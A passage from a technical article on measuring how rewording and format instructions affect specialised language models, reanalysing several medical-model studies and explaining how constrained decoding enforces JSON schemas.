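independent outputs. For 100 inputs, ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 180. Adding more wordings soon stops helping. However many wordings the tester uses, 100 inputs with this correlation are never worth more than 200 independent outputs.

The correlation can be estimated from changed verdicts. If the pass rate is p under both wordings and the verdicts differ on a share D of the inputs, then

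ρ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

In the earlier clinic example, 90% of outputs passed under each prompt and the verdicts differed on 12% of cases. The correlation is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.18, or one third, and 1,000 outputs from ten wordings would give only as much information as 250 independent outputs.

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate how correlated the outputs are. If 1,000 clean outputs came from 100 inputs, the safe choice is therefore to count the inputs, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, however strong the correlation. Treating the outputs as independent would give a bound of 0.3%.

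If some outputs fail, a *bootstrap* gives a margin of error for any of the summaries, including reliable@k. A program draws inputs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the set contains. It keeps all the results for each drawn input together and recalculates the summary. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. Drawing individual outputs instead of whole inputs would treat an input's wordings as independent and make the interval too narrow.

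*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a bootstrap that redrew whole families 10,000 times. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so small differences between the leading models mean little. The bootstrap doesn't work if the test found no failures, because every redrawn set is then perfect too, and the 3/n rule has to replace it.

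### Wordings as a sample

The choice of wordings adds uncertainty to a reliability figure only when the figure is meant to cover wordings that weren't tested. If the clinic uses only five templates and tests all five, it has no untested wordings to account for. But if the five stand for whatever its staff might write next year, they are a small sample, and another five could give a different result.

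Suppose five wordings have pass rates of 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 72%, each measured on 1,000 cases. The mean is 90%. For these five wordings, the margin from the choice of cases is at most about 2 points. For wordings in general, the standard deviation between the five rates is 10.1 points, and the usual formula for small samples gives a margin of 2.78 × 10.1 / √5, or about 13 points. The upper end would be 103%, so the formula is only a rough guide, but testing more cases under the same five wordings would barely reduce the uncertainty about wordings in general.

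A small set of wordings can also miss the bad ones. If one reasonable wording in ten breaks the model, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five randomly chosen wordings all work. Testing 29 wordings gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that fails. If five wordings all work, the share of bad ones could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### How many inputs and wordings a claim needs

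The table gives rough minimums. Those for comparing pass rates give an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference, assuming that the verdicts under two wordings differ on about 12% of cases, as in the clinic's example.

| Claim | Wordings | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt fails in under 1% of cases | 1 | 300 with no failures, or about 475 with one |
| One fixed prompt fails in under 0.1% of cases | 1 | 3,000 with no failures |
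| Two templates differ by 5 points | 2 | about 370 |
| Two templates differ by 2 points | 2 | about 2,350 |
| Specialisation widened the gap between two wordings by 5 points | 2 | about 750, on both models |
| reliable@5 for five templates in use is about 90%, give or take 3 points | those 5 | about 400 |
| Fewer than one reasonable wording in ten breaks the model | 29, none of them bad | about 50 each |

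Comparing two templates takes about 7.84·(D − δ²)/δ² inputs, where δ is the difference to detect. Halving δ requires roughly four times as many inputs. Testing whether specialisation made a model more sensitive to rewording takes about twice as many inputs as comparing two templates on one model, because the gap between templates is uncertain for both models.

In the last row, a bad wording is one with a pass rate below 80%, when 95% is normal. Flagging any wording with seven or more failures in 50 cases catches a wording with an 80% pass rate about nine times in ten and rarely flags a normal one. Any flagged wording should get a second run on new cases. Testing 29 wordings on 50 cases each takes only 1,450 outputs, so most of the test's budget should go to finding more wordings.

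All of these figures hold only if the test inputs and wordings are independent samples of what the system will receive in use. Ten notes about the same patient count as fewer than ten independent inputs. Similarly, 29 rewordings by one language model in one session probably share its habits, so they cover less variety than 29 prompts by different people.

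## Judging published tests of specialised models

Most published figures on rewording and specialised models come from medicine, and four questions cover much of what a reader needs to judge them. Did the researchers score the format separately from the answer? Did every rewording keep the format instruction? Did they also test the general model that the specialised one came from? Did they use enough inputs? No study in this section clearly meets all four criteria, but several report enough numbers for a reader to work out findings that the researchers did not point out.

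### What each question catches

A study that reports only accuracy, or takes answers from the model's probabilities, can't show how often the format failed.

Answering the second question requires the full text of the prompts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of model judges, is unusually careful here. It lists five templates for choosing the better of two responses, and all five ask for A or B. Even so, one template ends "Answer A or B only" and another "Reply with A or B". The reply "A, because it is more accurate" breaks the first instruction but arguably satisfies the second, so a strict scorer would need the same rule in both templates.

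A specialised model needs a matched general model for comparison because general models vary widely in their sensitivity to format instructions. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks with five families of format instructions, using 140,000 outputs. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and differences in accuracy largely tracked whether a program could parse the output. A gap between a medical model and an unrelated general one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

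An accuracy near 50% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Showing that specialisation widened a gap between wordings by 5 points takes about 750 questions, and most of the studies below use far fewer.

### Unreadable replies and a 10-token cap

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three medical tests. MedQA and MedMCQA are exams with four options per question, and PubMedQA questions are answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from a research abstract. Each question was worded in five styles (original, formal, simplified, roleplay and direct), for a total of 15,000 replies. The models ran at temperature 0, with replies capped at 10 tokens. A program took the first standalone letter from A to D, or the first "yes", "no" or "maybe",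 as the answer and marked every other reply as unknown.

Meditron-7B, the only medical model of the five, gave no valid answer in 99.0% of its PubMedQA replies. The rates for the four general models, all instruction-tuned, ranged from 0.0% to 7.2%.

Without instruction tuning, Meditron probably continued the prompt, and the token cap made this worse. A reply that began "Based on the findings reported in the abstract, the answer is" would hit the cap before it reached "yes". *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes the same fault with a 50-token cap, where general models reasoned in prose and ran out of tokens before writing the boxed answer. A rerun with a cap of a few hundred tokens would show how many of Meditron's 990 unreadable replies were cut off before they gave an answer.

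Hariprasad concludes that medical knowledge is not enough without the ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, but the study can't show the effect of medical training because it didn't test Llama 2 7B, Meditron's base model. Llama 2 7B also had no instruction tuning and might have failed just as often.

The exam results are more informative about wording. These are Meditron's figures:

| Test | Original | Formal | Simplified | Roleplay | Direct | Unknown, all styles |
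|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4.0% | 26.5% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 22.8% |
| MedMCQA | 4.0% | 33.0% | 30.0% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 22.4% |
| PubMedQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 99.0% |

Meditron's MedQA results suggest that its format failures depend on prompt wording, although Hariprasad attributes them to a basic inability to give structured replies and explicitly not to prompt sensitivity. Under the original wording, 8 of 200 answers were correct. If the readable replies were right about as often as under the other wordings, only about 28 were readable. The original wording would then account for roughly 172 of the 228 unreadable replies, a failure rate of 86%, compared with about 7% for the other four wordings. Yet the original prompt, "Answer with only the option letter", makes almost the same request as the formal one, "Respond with only the letter of the correct choice".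 If the estimate is right, wording has a very large effect on format, which the paper doesn't report because it gives the rate of unreadable replies only as a total.

Format failures also affect the study's consistency score, which measures agreement across the five styles. Hariprasad writes that unreadable ("unknown") replies stayed in the calculation, but doesn't explain how they were counted. They must have counted as disagreement, because Meditron scored 0.010 on PubMedQA, where only ten of its 1,000 replies were readable. If unreadable replies had counted as matching one another, the score would have been close to 1.

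On MedQA, Phi-3 Mini scored 0.698 and Llama 3.2 scored 0.776, a difference that Hariprasad reports as highly significant. But a program could not read 10.5% of Phi-3 Mini's replies, against 0.8% of Llama 3.2's. Among readable replies, agreement is about 78% for both models. Almost all of the apparent difference in how steadily they answer therefore comes from how often the program could read their replies.

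The study's main practical advice, to avoid roleplay prompts, has a similar weakness. Phi-3 Mini's MedQA accuracy was 48.0% with the direct prompt and 26.5% with the roleplay prompt. In the printed examples, four of the prompts ask for the letter alone, while the roleplay prompt ends only with "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):". The four include the direct prompt, although the methods section describes it as having no explicit instruction. Phi-3 Mini had 105 unreadable replies on MedQA, and if about 90 of them came from the roleplay prompt, they would account for the entire drop. The formal prompt also assigns a role ("You are a medical expert") but did no comparable harm, and Llama 3.2 got its best PubMedQA result, 65.0%, with the roleplay prompt.

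The unknown rate isn't a strict format score either. In one printed example, the prompt asks for only the letter, but Phi-3 Mini writes "Option A: Inferior vena" and the program accepts it as A. A clinic's software that expected a single character would reject that reply.

### Readable replies that the parser misread

A parser can also find an answer that the model never gave. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma. On 4,183 MedMCQA questions, the smaller model scored 47.6% when the prompt asked for just the letter and 41.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning first. They report the unparseable replies separately, at 1.4% and 2.1% respectively, and argue that the difference is too small to explain the 5.7-point drop.

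But their parser took the first valid letter it found, and replies were capped at 256 tokens. In their own example, the step-by-step reply begins with "A) Tuberculosis", calls it rare in children, and moves on to option B before it is cut off. They took the recorded answer, A, as the model's choice, but more likely the model was still going through the options. If this happened often, the share of recorded A answers should rise with step-by-step reasoning. It rose from 45.9% to 52.3%, although A is correct for only 32.2% of the questions. Counting the truncated replies, and rescoring the rest by their last stated answer, would show how much of the drop is real.

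Meditron's accuracy on the two exams was close to guessing, yet only just over 1% of its replies were readable and disagreed with its most common answer to the same question. Always answering A may explain both results. It would score about 32% on MedMCQA, because A is the correct answer to that share of questions, and this is in line with the 29.5% to 33.5% in the table. Hariprasad's parser alone could create this pattern, because it would read a continuation such as "A 23-year-old man" as option A. Hariprasad has published the scored data, so anyone can check this by counting the letters. Until someone does, the study isn't evidence that Meditron could answer the questions correctly and failed only in how it output the answers.

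Sadanandan and Behzadan scored MedGemma by the option letter with the highest probability instead of by its written reply. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8%, and they attribute much of the difference to output formatting. However, unparseable replies can account for at most 1.4 of those 4.2 points. The larger model's apparent gain of 26.3 points comes from comparing 64.5% on MedMCQA with 38.2% on PubMedQA, which are different tests.

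The study also doesn't isolate rewording. Some prompts add worked examples, some ask for reasoning, and the "answer-only" prompt drops the format instruction. Even then, fewer than 2.5% of replies could not be parsed. MedGemma evidently answers a four-option question with a letter by default, so this task is a weak test of whether it follows a format instruction. Sadanandan and Behzadan also conclude that prompting techniques proven on general models don't transfer to medical ones, but they did not test the general Gemma model for comparison.

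The paper's most dramatic result is that reordering the options changed MedGemma's answer 59.1% of the time. In three of the four reorderings, accuracy fell to between 20% and 27%. But in a separate experiment on 1,000 questions, which mapped the answers back to the original options, accuracy over four orderings averaged 45.1% with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. Failing to map the letters back when scoring the first experiment would produce this contradiction. It would also explain why accuracy stayed at 47.6% in the one reordering that left the correct answer in place.

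### Two rates that have to be multiplied

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, comes closer to a separate format score. The study put 100 MedMCQA questions to two general and three medical models in three conditions: unchanged, with medical terms swapped for synonyms ("lexical"), and with the phrasing restructured ("syntactic"). The printed example asks for JSON with the keys "answer" and "explanation". Alkaeed defines two rates:

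response rate = valid responses / all responses

follow-up instruction rate = responses that followed the instructions / valid responses

The second rate excludes invalid responses, so it can be high even for a model that rarely gives a valid one. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all responses that were valid and followed the instructions. For the medical model BioLlama3 with unchanged prompts, this is 0.9912 × 0.9930, or 98.4%.

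| Model | Unchanged | Lexical | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (general) | 98.2% | 91.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama3 (general) | 98.4% | 92.8% | 89.6% |
| BioLlama3 (medical) | 98.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| ClinicalBERT (medical) | 96.5% | 91.5% | 86.6% |
| BioBERT (medical) | 95.7% | 90.8% | 84.2% |

Alkaeed calls BioLlama3 the most robust model. Its follow-up instruction rate did hold up best in the syntactic condition, at 95.3% against 94.5% for Llama3, but its response rate fell further than Llama3's. The combined figure fell by 9.5 points for BioLlama3 and 8.8 for Llama3, a difference of less than one question in a 100-question test.

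The lower rows are hard to interpret because ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are *encoder-only* models, which turn a text into vectors for another program to classify and don't ordinarily write answers. Alkaeed used every model in its pretrained form, without fine-tuning, and does not explain how BioBERT followed a JSON instruction in 97.5% of its valid responses. Excluding those rows leaves only one medical model.

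"Response rate" also has two meanings in the paper. The formula counts valid responses, but the worked example marks the response rate as failed because the diagnosis is wrong, and the conclusion treats figures of 98–99% as accuracy. If the term means accuracy, the product measures joint success, but if it means validity, the product doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right. It probably means validity, because 99% accuracy for GPT-3.5 would be very surprising on an exam where MedGemma's larger version reached 64.5%.

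Some substitutions change the content. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Another turns a recommendation to start insulin "immediately" into "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy", which moves the urgency from the treatment to the recommendation. The format check is also lenient. The output that passes as perfect begins with "JSON format:", so a strict parser would reject it.

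The paper overstates its results. Alkaeed bases the claim that syntactic changes lead to "a total systemic collapse" on a single printed output. In the results, the response rate fell by about 5 points and the follow-up instruction rate by 4 to 7. A combined loss of about 10 points would matter a great deal to a clinic, but most outputs still passed.

### Medical models against the models they came from

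Two studies do include matched general models. The earlier one, *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024), used prompts written by medical professionals. The researchers hired twenty and kept the work of twelve, after removing those whose instructions were poor or incomplete. Each wrote one prompt for each of 16 tasks on hospital records. Ten tasks were yes/no classifications, such as whether a patient has asthma, and six were extractions, such as listing the drugs in a note. The researchers paired each of three clinical models with its general counterpart (Asclepius and Clinical Camel with Llama 2 Chat, MedAlpaca with Alpaca) and added Mistral as a seventh model.

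Classification was scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The gap between the best and worst prompts reached 0.6 on one task, so the worst prompt scored at most 0.4, below guessing. For extraction, the largest gap was 0.4 in F1.

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues state in their abstract that clinical models are "especially brittle", but their results are more mixed. Asclepius varied about as much as the general models on classification and seemed to vary least of all on extraction. Clinical Camel fits the claim better, with the widest spread and the lowest median in drug extraction, although its best prompt also produced the highest score. The general models except Alpaca scored higher on average than their clinical counterparts, but a lower average doesn't show that a model is more sensitive to prompt wording.

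The scoring also obscures the kind of failure that stopped the clinic's program. Because models don't always follow the requested format, the researchers ignored the written reply in classification and took whichever label had the highest score as the first token. Every prompt gave a usable answer this way, even if the model would have written a paragraph. For extraction, they parsed the written text, so a badly formed list and a missed drug both lowered F1, and the paper doesn't count unparseable outputs separately. The doctors could also choose how to ask for the list, so the requested format may have changed along with the wording.

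Five of the classification tasks had only 86 patients. One of them, alcohol abuse, is the paper's opening example of a large gap. With so few patients, the difference between the best and worst of twelve prompts includes a good deal of random variation. The models date from 2023, and the study is best read as the first careful attempt at this comparison.

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared ten medical language models with the exact models they came from. They chose each model's prompt separately by trying 11 formats on validation questions and keeping the best. They then recorded a win, tie or loss for each medical model on each dataset, counting only statistically significant differences as wins or losses.

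On questions of medical knowledge, asked without examples, the percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| How the model answered | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, strict matching | 8 | 50 | 31 |
| Restricted to the option letters | 15 | 61 | 13 |

More than half of the medical models' losses disappeared when both models could write only an option letter. This suggests that many losses came from how the medical models wrote their answers, though the restriction also replaces written answers with the most probable letter, which can change the option chosen. BioMedGPT-LM-7B is the clearest case. It lost to Llama 2 Chat on all eight datasets of clinical notes, often because it refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When it could write only an option letter, it won on four datasets, tied on one and lost on three.

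Fine-tuning results support the same explanation. When Jeong and colleagues trained both models of each pair on the test's own format, the medical ones won 14 of 26 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. Their average gain was only 1.6 points, so the medical training had taught them a little, and lost knowledge probably did not cause their earlier losses.

The study also shows how much a single fixed prompt can distort a comparison. If both models in a pair receive the prompt chosen for the medical one, and any difference in accuracy counts as a win, the medical models' wins rise from 8 to 66 out of 89. For Clinical Camel, with three worked examples in the prompt, changing only the choice of prompt changed the result from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses. In the printed example, the formats chosen for the two models differ in little more than whether the headings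 have asterisks or hash signs. General models are evidently sensitive to such details too, and a researcher who tunes a prompt on the general model could make its medical counterpart look just as bad.

Choosing the best prompt makes the comparison of ability fair, but it removes the variation that a test of brittleness has to measure. Jeong and colleagues needed validation scores for all 11 formats to choose the prompts, but they report results only for the chosen ones. The full scores would have shown which model in each pair has scores that vary more between formats.

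They also help with the disagreement over which model BioMistral was built from, since they list an instruction-tuned Mistral, as Doll and colleagues do. With its recommended prompt, BioMistral beat that model on four knowledge datasets and lost to it on none, but in Pator's test it almost never returned a parseable JSON list. Apparently, a specialised model can still produce the answer format its developers recommend after losing the ability to produce others.

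### Law, tool calls and judges

Evidence from law supports the same conclusion as the medical pairs, though less precisely. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) describes two legal models built by continued pretraining of Mixtral, followed by instruction tuning and preference training. They beat Llama 3 and Mixtral's instruction-tuned version on legal tests but were slightly weaker at following generic instructions, according to the paper because the original developers' instruction tuning is hard to replicate. The paper covers how well the models follow instructions but doesn't compare reworded prompts.

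In *function calling*, a model writes the name of a software tool and its arguments for a program to execute. It is a useful contrast because the specialisation consists of learning a format. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the share of outputs that parse as JSON from 7.34% to 99.44% for Deepseek-Coder and from 0% to 99.62% for Phi-3 Mini. Three other small models stayed at zero after fine-tuning. Deepseek-Coder had already reached 89.38% with a few examples in the prompt, which means much of its gain needed no training. The fine-tuned models also performed well when the prompt contained injected malicious instructions, which is encouraging, but this tests resistance to attack rather than to rewording.

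Training a model on one output format can harm its performance outside that format. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), which describes a robotics model, reports that fine-tuning on tool calls greatly improved the calls but left the model able to handle little else.

Patil, Mao and colleagues introduced the best-known test in this field in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) because there was no standard way to judge whether a tool call is valid. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the fourth version also tests format sensitivity. Its format-sensitivity scores could help show the effect of specialisation only for models tested both before and after their further training.

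Anyone who uses such scores should check what the scorer rejects. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) examines general Qwen3 models on 300 leaderboard-style items, with and without added guidance in the prompt. The guidance seemed to break 48 calls that had been correct, but 35 of them became correct again once the scorer accepted alternative key names. In most cases the model had written "function_name" where the scorer required "name", the same kind of problem as the clinic's. The models scored 79.3% with a prompt that gave only the output format, 69.3% with the full guidance and 58.0% with neither. If a fine-tuned model gains 20 points on such a test, some or all of the gain may come from learning the expected key names.

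*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that a fine-tuned judge trained on a single task with a fixed prompt becomes a classifier for that task and loses its ability to generalise. This fits the worry about models tied to one template, but the finding is about the quality of verdicts. A judge could grade badly on a new task and still return its verdict in the correct format.

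### Are specialised models more brittle?

| Study | Format scored separately | Format instruction kept | Matched general model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hariprasad | partly | not fully in the roleplay prompt | no | 200 per test |
| Alkaeed | yes, with an unclear definition | unclear | perhaps one | 100 |
| Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues | no | each doctor chose the form | three | 86 to 514 per task |
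| Sadanandan and Behzadan | partly | no | no | up to 4,183 |
| Jeong and colleagues | indirectly | yes, but only the best prompt counts | ten | enough for significance tests |

The evidence does not show that specialised models are more sensitive to rewording than the general models they came from. Only Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues measured this with several clearly matched pairs, and their results are mixed. Clinical Camel varied more than its general counterpart in extraction, while Asclepius apparently varied less. Alkaeed's one plausible pair shows no difference. Large gaps between prompts are also common in general models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and notes that instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity. A 20-point gap in a medical model is therefore not evidence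 that medical training caused it.

There is much better evidence that specialisation can make a model worse at following formats in general. BioMedGPT's results improved greatly once it could write only option letters, and every model in *InstructReplay* had a large drop in its IFEval score. But training on tool calls improved performance on the format it taught, so a model's field matters less than whether its training data asked for varied output formats. A medical model trained on such data could well be steadier than its general counterpart, but nobody seems to have compared the two on reworded format instructions.

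## Enforcing the format during generation

A company that runs a specialised model can avoid part of the brittleness problem by making invalid output impossible. *Constrained decoding* blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given grammar or schema. The clinic's model could then never write "diagnosis" where the contract requires "answer", however a colleague worded the prompt. The value under "answer" could still be wrong, and most of the evidence on how constrained decoding affects correctness comes from general models.

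### How blocking works

Before generation starts, a program called a *grammar engine* compiles the schema into a form it can use to check the output token by token. For simple schemas, this form is a *finite automaton*. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite automaton as a set of states, an alphabet, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state and a set of accepting states. Data that can be nested to any depth needs a more powerful grammar, because a finite automaton can't keep track of an unlimited number of open braces.

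During generation, the engine tracks the current state. At each step, it finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. The decoding rule picks one of the remaining tokens, and the engine moves to the next state. This repeats until the output is complete.

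Suppose the contract allows only `{"label":"A"}` or `{"label":"B"}`. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` | 0.60 | 1 |
| | a code fence | 0.30 | 0 |
| | `The` | 0.10 | 0 |
| `{` | `"label":"` | 0.80 | 1 |
| | `"answer":"` | 0.20 | 0 |
| `{"label":"` | `A` | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| | `B` | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| | `unclear` | 0.20 | 0 |
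| `{"label":"A` | `"}` | 0.40 | 1 |
| | `naemia` | 0.60 | 0 |
| `{"label":"B` | `"}` | 0.90 | 1 |
| | `12` | 0.10 | 0 |

Without blocking, sampled decoding at a temperature of 1 produces the A output 9.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4) and the B output 13.0% of the time. The other 77% of outputs are invalid. With blocking, all outputs are valid, and 62.5% of them are A.

Blocking has also changed which label is more likely. B makes up 57% of the valid outputs that the model would have written unaided. But the model often wrote "A" as the start of "Anaemia", and once the engine forbids the rest of that word, all of those runs end up as label A, whatever A stands for. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls the method myopic because it checks that a valid ending exists but ignores how likely the model was to write it. Grammar-aligned decoding methods are designed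 to keep the model's own proportions (57% for B here), but they can only approximate them because the exact calculation is intractable.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only complete outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* promises valid JSON that matches the schema if the reply contains no refusal and generation did not stop early. The software must therefore still check the stop reason.

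An engine may also enforce only part of the schema. According to Databricks' *Structured outputs*, the company's service accepts at most 64 keys and does not enforce length limits such as `maxLength`. In Verma's study, most of the errors hidden under code fences were overlong texts, so a service like this would remove the fences but leave most of those errors. Strict length enforcement, however, can cut text off. If the clinic's limit is 400 characters, the engine permits only a closing quotation mark after the 400th, so an explanation that stops mid-word passes the check.

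Some rules relate one field to another. For example, Verma's schemas required the confidence category to agree with the numerical confidence. JSON Schema cannot express custom checks like this, so the validate-and-retry loop still has to apply them after generation.

The largest gap in enforcement is that a model can still give a wrong answer in valid form. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five general models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks each, with and without enforcement. The models produced schema-valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without enforcement and on all 14 with it. Enforcement also improved some content. Two models that had written receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", got every value right once the engine allowed only numbers.

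Another task was to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required only at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one engine. The body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", but it got full marks because Chavan's scorer checked only that the required parameters were present.

### JSONSchemaBench

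*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of the engines themselves. It contains 9,558 real schemas from public code, tool definitions, server configurations and other sources, and tests six engines on all but the easiest and hardest sets of schemas. Four of the engines are open-source (Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp and XGrammar), and the other two are from OpenAI and Google (Gemini). The open-source engines all ran Llama-3.2-1B with greedy decoding and one output per schema, with limits of 40 seconds for compiling and 40 seconds for generating.

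*Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. *Empirical coverage* is the share for which its output is also valid. The table gives declared coverage first.

| Engine | Tool definitions | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% / 90% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
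| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 77% / 57% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 72% / 29% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |
| Gemini | 86% / 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

For simple tool definitions, even a model with a billion parameters produced valid output 90% of the time without enforcement. The open-source engines accepted many large schemas that they then failed to satisfy, and Outlines failed mostly because it ran out of time. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the large schemas but almost always succeeded on those it accepted. Rejection is the better failure for a developer because it causes an error before launch.

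Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. They call an engine *under-constrained* if it lets invalid output through and *over-constrained* if it blocks valid output. XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 categories and Guidance in one, but Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories and XGrammar in three. Guidance did best overall, but the benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's own repository. The results are almost two years old, so a company should test its own schema on the current version of its engine.

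Enforcing the format can speed generation up or slow it down, depending on the tool. On tool definitions, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, against 15.4 without enforcement, because it skips the model whenever the grammar allows only one continuation. Outlines took 30.3 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of that time on reasoning and classification tasks. The study used nine prompt combinations per condition and another model to extract the answers. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text and 49% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 87% to 23%. JSON often improved scores on the classification tasks.

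These drops occurred when prompts asked for JSON but nothing enforced it, and many may have been format failures. Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of Claude's JSON replies on GSM8K, close to its 63-point drop, and in 23% of Llama 3 8B's, close to its 26-point drop. If the error rates describe the same runs, they account for most of the loss in both models. GPT-3.5 had almost no parsing errors, so its loss needs another explanation, possibly the order of the keys. On a different task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote "answer" before "reason", so it answered before reasoning.

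Tam and colleagues found small differences between OpenAI's newer schema enforcement and free text when they tested GPT-4o mini. With enforcement, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, against 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on the letters task, against 83.1% in free text.

Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied in 2024 that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. Geng and colleagues reran three of the tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K was 80.1% without enforcement and 81.6% to 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. On the other two tasks, the gains ranged from 0 to 3.3 points. The paper gives no margins of error, and accuracy differed about as much between engines as it did between enforcement and no enforcement.

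Lee and colleagues measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. They had six open-weight models answer mathematics, science and logic problems in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and recovered answers even from broken outputs. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when an engine also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request.

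The decoder's share of the loss was larger for JSON on mathematics, the combination closest to what Tam and colleagues tested, although Lee and colleagues treat that share as minor. Averaged over the six models, requesting JSON lowered mathematics scores by 6.6 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3-3B lost 12 points from the request and 23 with enforcement.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach a more favourable conclusion, with a proof. Let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. A valid output y that the model would write with probability P(y) then has, under enforcement, the probability

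P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

In the small example, the probability of the B output rises from 0.1296 to 0.1296 / (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.375. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by the Z values never makes a valid output less likely. If the prompt stays the same and the schema permits the right answer, enforcement can't reduce the share of outputs that are both valid and correct.

That share counts only replies that are both correct and in the required format. Correct answers in the wrong format already count as failures, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they stay correct under enforcement. In the accompanying experiments, enforcement raises Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K in JSON from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its replies parsed without enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues count JSON in a code fence as a failure, which they admit may seem harsh.

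Lee and colleagues scored leniently, so their figures are closer to P(C), the share of correct answers in any form. Enforcing the format can lower P(C). In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write "89,000", which a lenient scorer would accept, but the engine blocks the comma, so the model writes a zero instead and ends up with "890000".

The two results are compatible. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. If validity and correctness were independent, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct would have risen from about 32% to 51%, even though slightly fewer answers were right.

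### Reasoning first, format second

Letting the model reason before it has to fill in the structure recovers most of the loss. In their January paper, Nguyen and colleagues let a model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the engine permits only the final JSON. The token that normally ends the model's reply is a safer trigger than an opening brace, which can occur in the middle of the reasoning.

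With this method, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 48.9% when it had to write JSON from the first token. But the prompts apparently asked for a plain-text answer, which put the all-JSON condition at a disadvantage. In the October paper, where the prompts matched the enforced format, the same model scored 77.8% and 71.8%, respectively. Most of the original 29-point gap therefore seems to come from the mismatch between the prompts and the enforced format.

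Lee and colleagues tried two other ways of separating the steps. Answering in free text and reformatting in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Hidden reasoning before the answer improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11.

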